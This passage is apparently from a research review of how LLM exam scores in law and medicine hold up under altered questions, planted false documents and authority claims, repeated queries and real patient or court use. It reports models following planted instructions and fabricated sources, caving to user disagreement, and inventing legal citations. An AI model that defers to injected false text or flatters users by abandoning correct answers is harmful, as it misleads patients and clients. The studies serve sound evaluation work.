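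They also tested groups of offences that are easy to confuse, such as theft and fraud. When at least one article in the group applied, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right ones 59 percent of the time. Its most common error was leaving out an article that applied, which it did in 39 percent of these cases. It chose a wrong article from the group in only 6 percent.

The results look far worse for changes that should not matter, but these changes were hostile additions rather than simple rephrasings of the facts. When Chen and colleagues added text such as an invented legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict, GPT-5.2 kept the same list of articles in only 5.7 percent of pairs. The cases involved four or five articles each on average, and a single different article counted as a change. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-5.2 gives the same list twice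 for an unaltered case. The result is good evidence that planted instructions can mislead the model, but weak evidence about harmless changes, such as a change to the tenant's job.

An older experiment, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), comes closer to that kind of change. It gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tried on 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and disregarded sympathy, while the defendant's character influenced the judges slightly. In this one case, the model was better than the judges at ignoring a fact with no legal weight. Some lawyers would not call that an advantage, because they think judges should temper rules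 with fairness.

### Altering the documents

Lawyers usually look up the text that governs a problem and check that it is still in force, rather than answer from memory. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this step with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its life. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from pairs of acts in EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. For comparison, the researchers used medical questions from MedQA, each with a passage of supporting text.

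One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, just after a new regulation came into force. The new regulation replaced the earlier rules for saithe but not for herring, so the correct answer names a different regulation for each fish.

Each model answered first from memory, then with the two original documents, and then with altered copies. In the fishing example, the altered copy has the word "uniform" in its title and a new clause that applies the regulation to all fishing voyages. The provisions on herring are no longer in their original place. The instructions warned the models that some details might be incomplete or misleading.

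| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, originals | EU law, altered | Medicine, no passage | Medicine, sound passage | Medicine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

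The original documents raised the legal scores by 21 to 36 points, while the medical passages raised the medical scores by only one to three. This difference is unsurprising, because the legal questions covered details that few people would remember, such as which regulation applied to herring in 1983. With the altered documents, most of the legal scores fell below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the models must have been following the misleading text. Altering a small part of the text was enough to cause much of the drop. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of the model in the table, scored 88.4 percent with the originals and 35.7 percent when only a fifth of the text had misleading changes.

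Molfetta and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that models defer to false sources more readily in law than in medicine. Four of the seven models they tested scored lower on the altered medical questions than on the altered legal ones, and only the two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine.

They also found that larger models resisted the altered documents less well, which they see as a sign that stronger models are more inclined to rationalise false authority. But a model should change its answer when the text of the law changes, unless it has good reason to distrust the text. The altered regulation does seem to cover herring, and a lawyer who had only that copy might well choose the same wrong answer. Broadly, the models that made the best use of the original documents were also the ones most misled by the altered copies. Llama-3.1 8B, which resisted best, got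 much less out of the originals.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 percent of the questions correctly without any documents and 14.0 percent with the altered ones, so on at least 56 percent of the questions it went from a right answer to a wrong one, despite the warning. A lawyer who remembered the rule would probably have noticed the conflict and looked for another copy, which the models had no way to do. The risk is greatest in products that search for legal documents and pass them to a model, since an outdated or corrupted text could produce a confident wrong answer with a real citation, unlike the invented citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court.

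A model wrote all the questions, so they may contain errors. Three other models audited a sample of 100. Molfetta and colleagues also ran the reasoning models on a low setting, which limited Gemini to 1,024 tokens of thinking before each answer. The models might have detected more of the alterations on a higher setting.

Pressure from a user can have a similar effect to a false document. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that one legal model withstood repeated pushback on fewer than 7 percent of questions. It gave up most of its correct answers when the user simply disagreed, before claiming any legal credentials. In the medical tests, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up many answers when a user cited a senior clinician.

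### Right answers without the question

Molfetta and colleagues also changed the format of some older, public questions on professional law, jurisprudence and international law. In one version, they gave the models only the four answer options, without the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash still averaged 65.4 percent, down from 87.3 percent with the question, and GPT-OSS 120B averaged 59.8 percent, down from 77.6 percent. On international law, Gemini scored 84.3 percent without the questions and 90.1 percent with them.

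A result like this first raises doubts about the test. If a model can find the right answer from the options alone, that answer is poor evidence of understanding, as with the chest radiology benchmark that a model beat without the X-rays. The wrong options may be shorter or more extreme than the right one, and a model can learn to use such patterns from other exams. Some questions may only ask which of four statements is true, and a good lawyer could also answer those from the options alone. A model may also have seen the options in training.

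It is also a warning about the model, because nobody can tell from the score which of these routes the model took. A model that relies on the style of the options will do worse with a client, who doesn't supply any. Gemini gained 22 points on average when it could see the question, so it was certainly using the question. Molfetta and colleagues therefore go too far when they call their format tests definitive evidence that models exploit patterns in the options instead of reasoning. Medical questions have the same weakness to a lesser degree, with Gemini answering 52.2 percent of them correctly from the options alone.

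Both models did even worse on the law questions when "None of the provided options is correct" replaced the right answer. Gemini averaged 51.8 percent and GPT-OSS 120B averaged 46.4 percent. This change has the same drawbacks in law as in medicine. Four milder changes, such as labeling the options with Roman numerals or always putting the right answer last, moved each model's average by at most about six points, a modest shift for models described as sensitive to superficial formatting.

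### The same question, twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often answers change when the question stays the same. They used 500 cases from the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The models then had to decide which party should win.

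Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave each model the identical text 20 times for each question. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words, to zero. They counted a question as unstable if any of the 20 answers differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. They also tested o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 28 percent of those.

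All four models are now old, and their successors may have different rates. The measure is also strict, since a model that gives the less common answer 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of giving it at least once in 20 tries. GPT-4o and Gemini each answered many questions the same way on nearly every try.

The reason a model's answers vary at temperature zero is uncertain. One likely cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis may then change too.

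These cases also divided the judges. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The paired answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In one case, about free speech in advertising, the answer depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, and reasonable people can disagree about that. All three main models agreed with the actual court 46 to 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

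This reply answers the charge that the models misunderstood the law, but their inconsistency can still do harm. Two judges who disagree can each hold a settled view, but here a single model reached both conclusions from the same page. Courts take it seriously when a judge decides by chance. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who had resolved a child custody matter by tossing a coin. However, judges might also be inconsistent if they decided the same case 20 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, and nobody has tested this.

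Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, also used split decisions, because they wanted questions with no agreed right answer. They had models argue each side of 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, while other models acted as judge. The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, according to *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* in Scottish Legal News, compared with the 50 percent expected if advocacy made no difference. Some effect is desirable, because a judge should consider both sides' arguments, but in some match-ups the stronger advocate won more than 90 percent of the time.

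Consistency does not guarantee a good answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment testing whether models would recommend breaking a contract when a better deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time, so two highly consistent models gave opposite advice.

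Questions with a definite answer are a fairer test of newer models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could decide if people in short scenarios qualified under written rules. All the leading models got all 43 scenarios right for one provision with several ways to qualify. On a section with exceptions nested three deep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90 percent and GPT-5-mini scored 75 percent. The scenario that caused the most errors involved a 59-year-old veteran and two separate exemptions, which models conflated. Claude Opus 4.6 got it wrong in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 got it right in all three.

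Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same section then rose from 89.7 percent in March to 98.5 percent in April, although the model's name did not change. A law firm could therefore test a model one month and get different answers from it the next.

### Typing errors and scenery

Exam questions are written in tidy prose with the irrelevant facts removed, and people without a lawyer don't write that way. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) imitated two features of such people's writing in 100 multiple-choice questions from the Swiss law exams that Fan and colleagues had collected. They first added typing errors, as often as one every two words. Then they added sentences about beautiful scenery, either in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after each question or two at a time between the question's own sentences.

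Accuracy generally fell for all three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini), and their ranking changed. More errors in the text did not always lower the score. Several of GPT-4.1-nano's answers began with a remark that the text probably contained a typo.

The scenery is more telling than the typing errors, because it can't alter the legal position and a human reader would skip it. Typing errors sometimes change a word. In one example, "real estate" became "real state", which a person would easily correct from context, though perhaps not if half the surrounding words were also damaged. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. A score on 100 questions has a margin of error of up to about 10 points either way, and all three models were small, cheap versions even when they were new. It is unknown whether the scenery would lower the score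 of a leading model from late 2026, but this would be easy to test.

### What ordinary people mean by a word

American judges often have to decide how an ordinary speaker would understand a word in a law or contract. In an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily meant. He reasoned that models learn from such a wide range of writing that they can predict how people use words.

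*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 138 short insurance scenarios. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policyholder in each scenario was covered, with about 30 judgments per scenario. Fifteen models answered the same question in nine phrasings. Some phrasings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was not covered.

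Of the 2,070 pairings of 15 models with 138 scenarios, only nine produced the same judgment in all nine phrasings. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to every scenario, so they can't have been responding to the facts.

The figure of nine makes the better models look worse than they were. GPT-4, which had passed the bar exam, gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that the double negatives are hard for people too. The human participants did not have to answer questions containing them. But difficult phrasing explains only part of the problem, because the models were still unanimous on only a third of the items when the four most troublesome phrasings were excluded.

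At its best, GPT-4 matched the majority of the human participants on 83 percent of the scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61 percent. The 83 percent is a generous estimate, because Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer "covered", but only 17 percent of people agreed.

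Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond predicting text, because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of that text. They also recorded each model's first word, so it could not reason before answering. Their results are strong evidence against the argument that a large amount of training text is enough, but we can infer little from them about how a current reasoning model would interpret "landscaping".

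## How much of the exam knowledge carries over to patients, records and clients?

A language model's medical and legal knowledge carries over well when someone gives it a complete account of the problem and can judge its answer. Much of the benefit disappears when a patient has to decide what to tell it, or when a lawyer files its text without checking it. A licensing exam tests neither situation, because the examiner has already chosen the facts and nobody acts on the answer.

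### Patients who ask a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could use a model to judge an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario. Participants had to choose a step and name the conditions behind their choice.

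The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, which works out to a little under half of cases. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group.

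| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The middle row comes from the transcripts and shows that scores dropped at two stages. On average, the models scored about 26 points lower when participants, rather than the researchers, described the case. The participants' final answers then scored at least 34 points lower than the models had in those conversations.

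Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Doctors get the missing information by interviewing patients, who often don't know which symptoms matter.

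The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations they focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". A model gave one participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The same brittleness that researchers found by changing exam questions appeared here without anyone trying to cause it.

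The second loss arose because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

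The comparison between 95 and 34 percent probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. The gap was much smaller on the level-of-care question, which had only one right answer, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The models by themselves were also far from reliable on that question, so better communication alone would not have made them safe advisers.

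Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios and found that the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right.

Using a second language model to play the patient did not predict the human participants' results much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. They were also unrealistically consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

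All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. The participants were also acting out a written case, so they did not feel a real patient's fear, but they could not answer questions about symptoms it left out.

### When the whole case goes in

A trial at Marburg University in Germany prevented the first of these losses by ensuring that the model received the whole case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three written cases in early 2025. Half could use GPT-4o and ordinary websites, and the other half only the websites. If students left out part of a case or changed the standard prompt, staff made them enter it again. The prompt asked for five possible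 diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation.

Students with GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for the other group and 71.6 percent for GPT-4o alone.

Results differed widely across the three cases. In the first, a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with GPT-4o were right, compared with none of the control group. The second patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. In the GPT-4o group, 73.5 percent of students had the right answer before consulting it, but only 52.9 percent did afterwards. GPT-4o had usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Two students asked it about the age limit for that diagnosis and kept their original answer. In the third case, lupus, about 94 percent of the GPT-4o group and 41 percent of the control group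 were right, judging from the overall totals.

Before the students used GPT-4o, the more confident ones were more often right. After using it, they were more confident on average, but their confidence was no longer clearly related to whether they were right. This could be a serious problem in a hospital, where doubt prompts a junior doctor to ask for help.

Three textbook cases are a narrow test, and GPT-4o may have been trained on them, since all were available online. The students who used GPT-4o had also tried each case once without it, so they got a second look that the control group did not. But that is very unlikely to explain a rise from none to 85 percent on a rare disease. For that kind of case, the students mainly lacked knowledge that GPT-4o could supply.

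The Marburg and UK studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. The students had medical training, a complete case, a tested prompt and a ranked list of answers, while the UK participants had none of these. My best guess is that the complete case mattered most for what GPT-4o suggested, and the training mattered most for what the students did with those suggestions.

Doctors do not always benefit much from using a model either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors with a model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Roemer and colleagues, by contrast, cite a study of primary care in Kenya in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent.

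### Real medical records

Doctors' notes are harder to read than exam questions because they are full of abbreviations, fragments and non-standard expressions. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical text in nine languages. Most tasks use hospital records or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. When models were given only instructions, the best score was 44.8 out of 100, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2, although it scored 92 on USMLE questions in another study.

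The score of 44.8 is the simple average of 87 task scores based on three different measures, not a share of tasks or questions. The trade magazine article *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) attributes the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model and wrongly takes the 44.8 to mean that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks.

Researchers usually score tasks with fixed labels by accuracy, as in an exam, and tasks that involve finding items in a text by F1 score. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's items that are correct and recall R is the share of the correct items that the model found. If a note mentions 12 symptoms and a model lists 10, of which 6 are correct, the model's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.55, or 55 out of 100.

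The measure for summaries and written answers is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the model's text shares with a reference text, regardless of meaning. If the reference is "No chest pain reported" and the model writes "The patient denies chest pain", the model gets about 40 out of 100 for a good answer, because the two sentences share only "chest pain".

| Type of task | Main measure | Best score of any model, instructions only |
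|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | F1 | 49.4 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Extracting events and their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in writing | ROUGE | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

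An exam score of 92 and a BRIDGE score of 44.8 are therefore not on the same scale, and the difference between them is meaningless. BRIDGE has no human baseline, so we don't know whether doctors would score 50 or 80. They would certainly score below 100, because they would word their summaries differently from the reference and because some tasks require a prediction that the record may not settle.

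Some of the low scores also came from the models' unfamiliarity with the required answers. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen worked examples to each prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and the best score rose to 55.5, achieved by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five examples can show a model what a particular hospital's labels look like, even though they can't teach it much medicine.

Comparisons within BRIDGE are more informative than the overall score. In one task, models judge whether a statement follows from a clinical note. The task exists in both English and a full Russian translation, and every model did better in English. The meaning was the same, so the drop in Russian is a real weakness, although a bad translation could account for some of it. Models also did poorly at medical coding, scoring only around 15 even with examples. Unlike human coders, the models could not look codes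 up, but a hospital that relied on a model's memory for its billing codes could expect most of them to be wrong.

Wu and colleagues could not test several newer models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on systems that met American privacy rules for health data. Medical Economics reports that the public leaderboard had grown to 107 models by June 2026.

### The early stages of a case

A doctor usually starts with a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and orders tests to narrow it down. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on this process, using 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They gave the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, each case in stages and asked for a differential diagnosis, the right tests,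 a final diagnosis and a treatment plan.

The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the research. But they got the differential diagnosis, the initial list of possible conditions, wrong more than 80 percent of the time. Every model received the later findings even if its first list was wrong, so an early mistake could not ruin the final diagnosis as it might in a clinic.

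The scoring made this contrast look larger than it is. A list failed if it omitted a correct disease or included a wrong one. Small errors add up, as in the Swiss law questions that offered 32 combinations. A model that was right about each of eight options 80 percent of the time would get the whole list right only about 17 percent of the time. A final diagnosis usually requires far fewer such judgments. In Rao and colleagues' statistical model of accuracy, differential diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. That gap is hard to reconcile with the failure rates unless the accuracy figures give credit for partly correct lists.

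Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rates do not establish this, because a list counts as a failure whether it has one disease too many or one too few, and no doctors took the test for comparison. The researchers also left reasoning settings off wherever they could, which may have lowered the scores.

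*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) compares AI models with two doctors on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, and the models overall matched or beat a mid-career physician. But on questions that described a patient's history and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 points below a chief physician. The size of the gap is uncertain because only two doctors took part, but its direction is consistent with the results from the staged cases.

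### Answers for law students

The strongest evidence that legal knowledge carries over comes from the Stanford study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), in which law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' 75 percent of the time. The sixteen professors came from fourteen American law schools and wrote the 40 questions themselves. Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues, taking about three minutes for each and doing no research.

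In 2025, two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions at a similar length. NotebookLM could consult the professors' casebook. The professors read pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would rather give a student. Some of the 2,918 comparisons were between two AI answers, so the 75 percent covers only those between an AI system and a professor.

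Gemini won 74.24 percent of comparisons on hypothetical cases, almost as high a share as on questions about what a case or statute says. Applying a rule to new facts is much closer to a lawyer's work than reciting it, so the result counts against the view that the models could only repeat what they had memorised. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the best professor did about as well as the AI systems. The professors flagged 3.53 percent of AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12.06 percent of their colleagues' answers.

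Longer answers tended to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI systems' lead. Access to the casebook did not help. NotebookLM, which had it, won only about 40 percent of its comparisons with plain Gemini.

The study measured which answer professors preferred, without checking whether it was correct. Experts will often notice a serious error in their own subject, so the preference is some evidence of quality. The three-minute limit matters more because, although it is realistic for a conversation after class, a lawyer advising a client has more time and is expected to check the sources. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team is not calling for wholesale adoption of AI tutors, although he thinks blanket scepticism may be just as unwarranted.

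### Invented citations

A legal argument in court must rest on real authorities, and chatbots sometimes invent them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where this has happened. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. The total was about 50 percent higher than the 1,455 cases Charlotin had listed in *AI Hallucination Cases* in May. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

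These counts don't measure how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI without this error. Charlotin's database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, so the true number is higher. The rapid growth probably reflects both wider use of AI and more suspicious judges.

Most of the lawyers and self-represented litigants caught filing AI-generated errors in court were using chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Specialised legal products look up real documents before they answer, but they can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such products, though they may have improved since.

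A multiple-choice exam cannot reveal this fault, because candidates never have to supply a source. The failure is also partly human, because looking up the invented cases would have shown that they did not exist, and nobody did this before the filings reached the courts.

### Whole pieces of work

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The research group Epoch AI has tested newer ones on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that these tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, whereas benchmarks often contain only what is easy to grade. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

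*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models, none of which met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters for this work. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

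Some results were encouraging, as two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. If the October and November scores are comparable, Claude Fable also gained 17 points in about a month. But Epoch is one small employer that set its own standard, and none of its tasks involves a patient or a client, so the results are only indirect evidence about medicine and law.

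### Which tasks carry over

Exam knowledge carries over well to explaining established law and to naming a disease from a complete description. Models from 2024 and 2025 already did both better than most of the professors and students in the trials. Exam knowledge carries over partly to reading medical records, where models are good at judging what a note implies but poor at assigning codes.

Exam knowledge does not reliably carry over to getting the facts from a worried member of the public, judging how urgently that person needs care, or citing legal sources that exist. It probably doesn't carry over reliably to drawing up a first list of possible diagnoses either, although the evidence for that is weaker. Invented sources are the easiest of these problems to catch, because a lawyer can look up every citation before filing. Only new trials with real people can show whether a newer model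 can question a patient well enough.

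## Why can a model score so high and still be thrown by small changes?

A language model computes its answer from everything in the prompt, including details irrelevant to the question. A high exam score shows that this usually produces the right answer on an exam, where the wording is tidy and the facts are true. Five causes could explain why small changes to the prompt reduce its accuracy so much. Several can act at once, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

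### Shortcuts in the answer options

A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer on a test but doesn't make it right. Training strengthens whatever predicts the answer, so a model can learn such cues along with the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four options: a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Soda is the only drink, so someone guessing without seeing the question might pick it as the odd one out. A more thoughtful guesser might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and sensibly choose the can.

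The toolkit flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. It does not flag a question when models use the options to work out what was really being asked. The high scores that models got on law questions they could not see probably include both kinds of guess, those based on the real question and those that are not.

Shortcuts can explain why a model's score falls when researchers replace or hide the answer options, but not why models make mistakes in ordinary conversation, which has no answer options. For example, two people who described the same brain bleed received opposite advice.

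### Contamination

A model that has memorised an answer may overlook a change to the question. Suppose the training data includes a question about a woman with a bladder infection, and the answer is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. If researchers add that she has severe kidney failure, which rules out that drug, the model may still choose it.

In medicine, the evidence that contamination causes this brittleness is weak. Models did as well on exams released after their training as on older ones, and they could reconstruct only a minority of hidden questions from the answer options. The best models also make mistakes on new, mostly private questions that aren't altered versions of familiar ones. Contamination may still inflate scores on old public benchmarks, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of brittleness.

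It is harder to rule out a looser kind of memory, in which the model has learned what usually follows what. This may be why GPT-4o suggested a brain bleed in a patient with no brain.

### Deference to the text in the prompt

Developers train models to use what a user gives them, so a model can answer a question about herring quotas correctly once it has the regulation. But a false regulation is presented in the same way as a true one, and a model that can't look things up can check it only against its memory and the rest of the prompt.

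*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 10,932 medical questions from five sources. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong option, and the researchers added one of these sentences to each question. In one case, a model chose the correct management for a melanoma, but switched to a wrong option when the added sentence supported it with a false threshold attributed to a medical authority.

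The tests covered 11 configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent. The models abandoned 51.5 percent of the answers they had originally got right, and in nearly nine out of ten of those cases they switched to the option that the false sentence supported. If the extra text had merely confused them, their errors would have been spread over all the wrong options.

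False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5 percent of right answers. Invented exceptions, such as a reason a patient can't take the usual drug, overturned 64.1 percent.

Some of these changed answers may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample and judged that the official answer was still right after the addition in 84.3 percent of cases. Even if the models changed their answer in all the other cases, those would make up less than a third of the changed answers.

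The models did far better when they saw claims for every option than when they saw a single unopposed claim. In this version, the prompt contained a true sentence supporting the right option and a false one supporting each wrong option. Average accuracy was 70.5 percent, almost the same as with no added text. The models still abandoned 18.7 percent of their right answers, but they made up for it by correcting wrong ones. They were clearly able to weigh competing claims.

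Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, asked whether the evidence in such a sentence matters or whether naming an answer is enough. They gave three models 8,627 of the same questions. One version added fabricated evidence for a wrong option, and another only asserted that this option was correct.

| Model | Chose the planted option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion |
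|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

Worryingly, an unsupported assertion had more effect than an argument. One possible reason is that a sentence naming the answer to an exam question looks like part of an answer key, which is normally reliable.

The effect also depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. The bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's chance of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, by 53 points when it had no stated source, and by only 4 points when it came from a patient. GPT-5.4 gives more weight to a guideline than to a patient's guess, as a doctor would, but in this test it had no way to find out that the guideline was false.

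Manczak and colleagues found the opposite order for the older GPT-4.1, which changed its answer far more often after a misleading passage than after a senior clinician's opinion. They sent these messages after the model had answered, whereas Linzmayer and Elhadad put the false sentence in the original question. Which kind of claim does more harm may well depend on when the model receives it.

### Misread images

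A model that accepts images converts each picture into numbers and processes them together with the text. If the conversion loses an object or puts it in the wrong place, everything that follows starts from a wrong description. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. There are four, and a model that misses one of them will get the answer wrong however well it can count.

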